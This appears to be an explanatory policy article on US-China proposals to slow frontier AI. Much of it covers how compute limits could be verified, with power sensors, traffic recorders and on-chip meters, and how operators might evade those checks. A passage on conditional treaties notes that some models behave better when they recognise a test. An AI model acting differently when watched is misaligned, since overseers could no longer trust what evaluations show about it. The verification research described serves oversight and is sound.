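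The plan has three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and those countries would then try to bring in authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, a Fortune article reposted by ChinaTechNews, reports that Amodei's minimum for a deal with Beijing was a promise that neither country would use AI to develop biological weapons. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was proposing American legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI systems improving themselves, but it still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

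Altman and Elon Musk agreed with the September call. Altman also tried flattery, suggesting that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). All three executives run companies near the front of the race, so a slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit them. Their interest is a reason to examine the terms they propose, but their account of the danger could still be true.

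### A proposal for the September dialogue

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, tried to turn pacing into an agenda for the first AI dialogue. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that the Americans begin by briefing the Chinese on the Hugging Face attack and answering their questions. The two sides would then work towards five results:

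1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow development.
3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control.
5. A statement by Trump and Xi about the danger of losing control of AI.

The Center for American Progress took the phrase "genuine security threat" from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which wanted talks to distinguish such threats from ordinary technological competition. CCTV also demanded that the United States prove any rules would bind American companies. The think tank thought this condition was easier to meet than it sounded, because Washington had already delayed American models while leaving openly released Chinese ones alone.

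It also gave Beijing a selfish reason to take part. An uncontrolled AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the Party probably worries most about an American company releasing a model too soon. In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, said AI threatened the Party's control and called for more government oversight.

The September summit produced only the first result, the incident channel. It also established a dialogue that could take up the others, but neither government has announced a working group on pacing. In July, Brookings had advised against this kind of agenda, preferring a modest exchange of technical practices that excluded export controls, open models and access to American models. Excluding those subjects would make the talks easier, but a pacing agreement would have to address them, because a country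 short of chips could still catch up by copying or downloading a rival's model.

### What the governments answered

The Trump administration gave several reasons for refusing. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump told reporters on 13 September that the US was leading China and suggested that safety rules could threaten that lead. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

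If Washington refuses to slow AI only because China would carry on, as Bessent said, then a Chinese offer that inspectors could check should change its answer. Such an offer would make no difference if Washington refuses because it wants to win, which was Trump's reason. Trump's existing power over companies lets him stop an American laboratory but not a Chinese one, which was why the letter's signers wanted international tools.

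Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interest. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he also called for open and inclusive development because AI affects the well-being of all humanity. He was answering a question about Amodei's essay, which called for continued chip restrictions on China as well as a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Press reports treated his answer as a rejection of a slowdown, but he did not say whether China would accept one without those restrictions.

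The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put the Chinese objection more carefully, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wanted help with safety while restricting China's computing power.

The United States could try to get around the deadlock by slowing its own AI development first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic rules would slow China as well, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. The group's earlier plan, *AI 2040*, put international coordination first. How well starting with domestic rules would work depends on how much Chinese progress comes from American models. If little of it does, the United States would mainly be giving up its lead.

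### How to check a limit on training

Most proposals to slow AI would limit computing power, because it is easier to track than ideas or data. Large training runs need buildings full of scarce chips and a lot of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI and found that the methods a treaty most needs are the least developed.

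The governments would first have to decide what to limit. The usual measure is the number of calculations in a training run. European law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, but regulators rely on developers to report the number. Suppose a treaty set the limit at 10<sup>26</sup> and a modern chip averages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second. A data centre with 30,000 of these chips would reach the limit in about 97 days, while one with 3,000 would take more than two and a half years.

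Next, each country would declare its chips and data centres. The other could check the list against manufacturers' sales records and electricity use, and use infrared cameras to look for heat from undeclared sites. Inspectors could then visit and check the chips' serial numbers. This would be easiest for chips from Nvidia and the few other companies that dominate the market. Verifying Chinese-made chips would require access to Chinese factories, and smuggled chips might not appear on any list.

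Developers can link several small data centres to train one model. In the example, ten sites with 3,000 chips each could together reach the limit in 97 days if their connections were fast enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspectors may need to monitor even sites with hundreds or low thousands of chips. It describes limits on the speed of connections between chips as promising, because large training runs need fast connections and running a finished model needs them less. Engineers could probably build these limits with existing technology, but the limits have many drawbacks.

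The third step is to find out what the declared chips are doing. A data centre may be training a new model or running a finished one for customers, which engineers call inference. Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking that chips run only inference would suit a complete pause on training. Under a pacing agreement, some training would continue, so inspectors would have to measure how much, which is harder. Lui warns researchers against putting most of their effort into inference-only checks.

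A chip's electricity use gives one clue to what it is computing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a coil around a chip's power supply to measure the current from outside. Software learned the pattern of permitted work and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. It caught all 188 attempts to hide training between periods of inference, usually within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a good result for one sensor, but 10,000 sensors performing the same way would give inspectors more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An operator could also train a model without setting off an alarm by secretly training while the software is learning, which can teach it to treat training as normal.

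A month earlier, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much computing an operator could hide by deliberately shaping its power use. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. One method of disguise hid at least 41%. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the amount they could not rule out fell to 5.9%.

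Those fractions come from tests on an older Nvidia chip, but they show roughly how much inspections could matter. At a site with 100,000 of the chips in the example, an operator who could hide 41% of the capacity would secretly reach 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in about ten weeks, while one who could hide 5.9% would take 16 months. Inspectors with good access could therefore delay a cheater considerably, but they couldn't guarantee that no one was cheating.

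Other devices would monitor a data centre's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a recorder on every connection to the outside world. The recorders would turn the traffic into short codes that reveal nothing about its contents, and an inspector could later have a sample of the work rerun to check whether the codes match. According to the paper, both sides would have to trust the recorders, because the operator might smuggle data past them and the inspector might use them to steal secrets.

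The most direct method would be a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip. In one design that Ansari describes, tiny circuits subtract each calculation from an allowance and need a new licence when the allowance runs out. Nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, by which time chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few companies.

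| Method | State in late 2026 | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | In use for business purposes | Companies' own data centres |
| Power meters and infrared images | In use, but imprecise | Whether a large computer is training AI or forecasting the climate |
| Current sensor outside the chip | Tested in experiments | Training hidden in the first recording |
| Recorder on outside connections | Proposed design | Work that stays inside, or data hidden in normal traffic |
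| Limits on links between chips | Proposed, probably feasible now | Training methods that need slower links |
| Meter inside the chip | Needs years of research | Older chips without one |

All of these would miss some progress, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. A fixed limit therefore grows weaker every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. Restricting research would address this weakness, but it would be hard to verify because researchers can work out a better algorithm without a large data centre.

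Ansari argues that the equipment needs to reveal tampering, not prevent it, which is also how inspectors guard nuclear material. Even equipment that only reveals tampering needs testing before a treaty depends on it. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a small group of engineers was working on the technology. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study published in November by a team that included Chinese scholars, examines how the two countries might use verification and argues that it could widen cooperation on risks that cross borders. The two governments could fund trials of rival devices now, at a data centre that neither considers sensitive, without agreeing to any limits.

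### Agreements that wait for danger

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is might still agree on what they would do if it became dangerous. A conditional agreement takes effect only when a model reaches a stated level, such as the ability to escape human control. An article in the South China Morning Post proposed a treaty of this kind soon after the tariff truce of May 2025. The treaty would keep the two countries from restricting AI too early, and a government that thought the danger was imaginary could sign it, expecting it never to apply. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly proposes shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce.

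Someone has to decide when a model has reached the danger level. The article in the South China Morning Post proposes giving this job to the international network of AI safety institutes, which would first have to admit China. Each country could instead judge its own models, but a company with a valuable new product and a government that wanted to win would both prefer a low danger score. A joint panel would be harder to influence, though if both countries had a veto, either could block the limit. A better arrangement might use testers from three countries, one of them outside both camps, and let testers from any two trigger a temporary halt. The testers would need access to unreleased models, which neither government has offered the other.

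Some models behave better when they recognise a test, so a danger level based on what a model did in a closed environment may be unreliable. Incidents are harder to fake, so the agreement could also apply after a serious one. The attack on Hugging Face might already have met that condition.

Deciding whom the limit would bind is harder. American companies would probably reach the danger level first. If only they had to stop, China would catch up, and Trump has shown no willingness to accept that. If both countries had to stop where they were, China would stay behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. A common ceiling would be fairer because China could keep developing until it reached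 the same level, but it would require Washington to give up its lead when that lead would be worth most.

A treaty that takes effect only once AI becomes dangerous would also need its verification tools prepared in advance. By the estimates Ansari cites, meters inside chips would take at least five and a half years to develop and spread, while Amodei feared a catastrophe within one year. If the governments signed such a treaty but didn't start building the equipment until a model crossed the danger threshold, they would have to rely on what inspectors could already do with power meters, sales records and visits.
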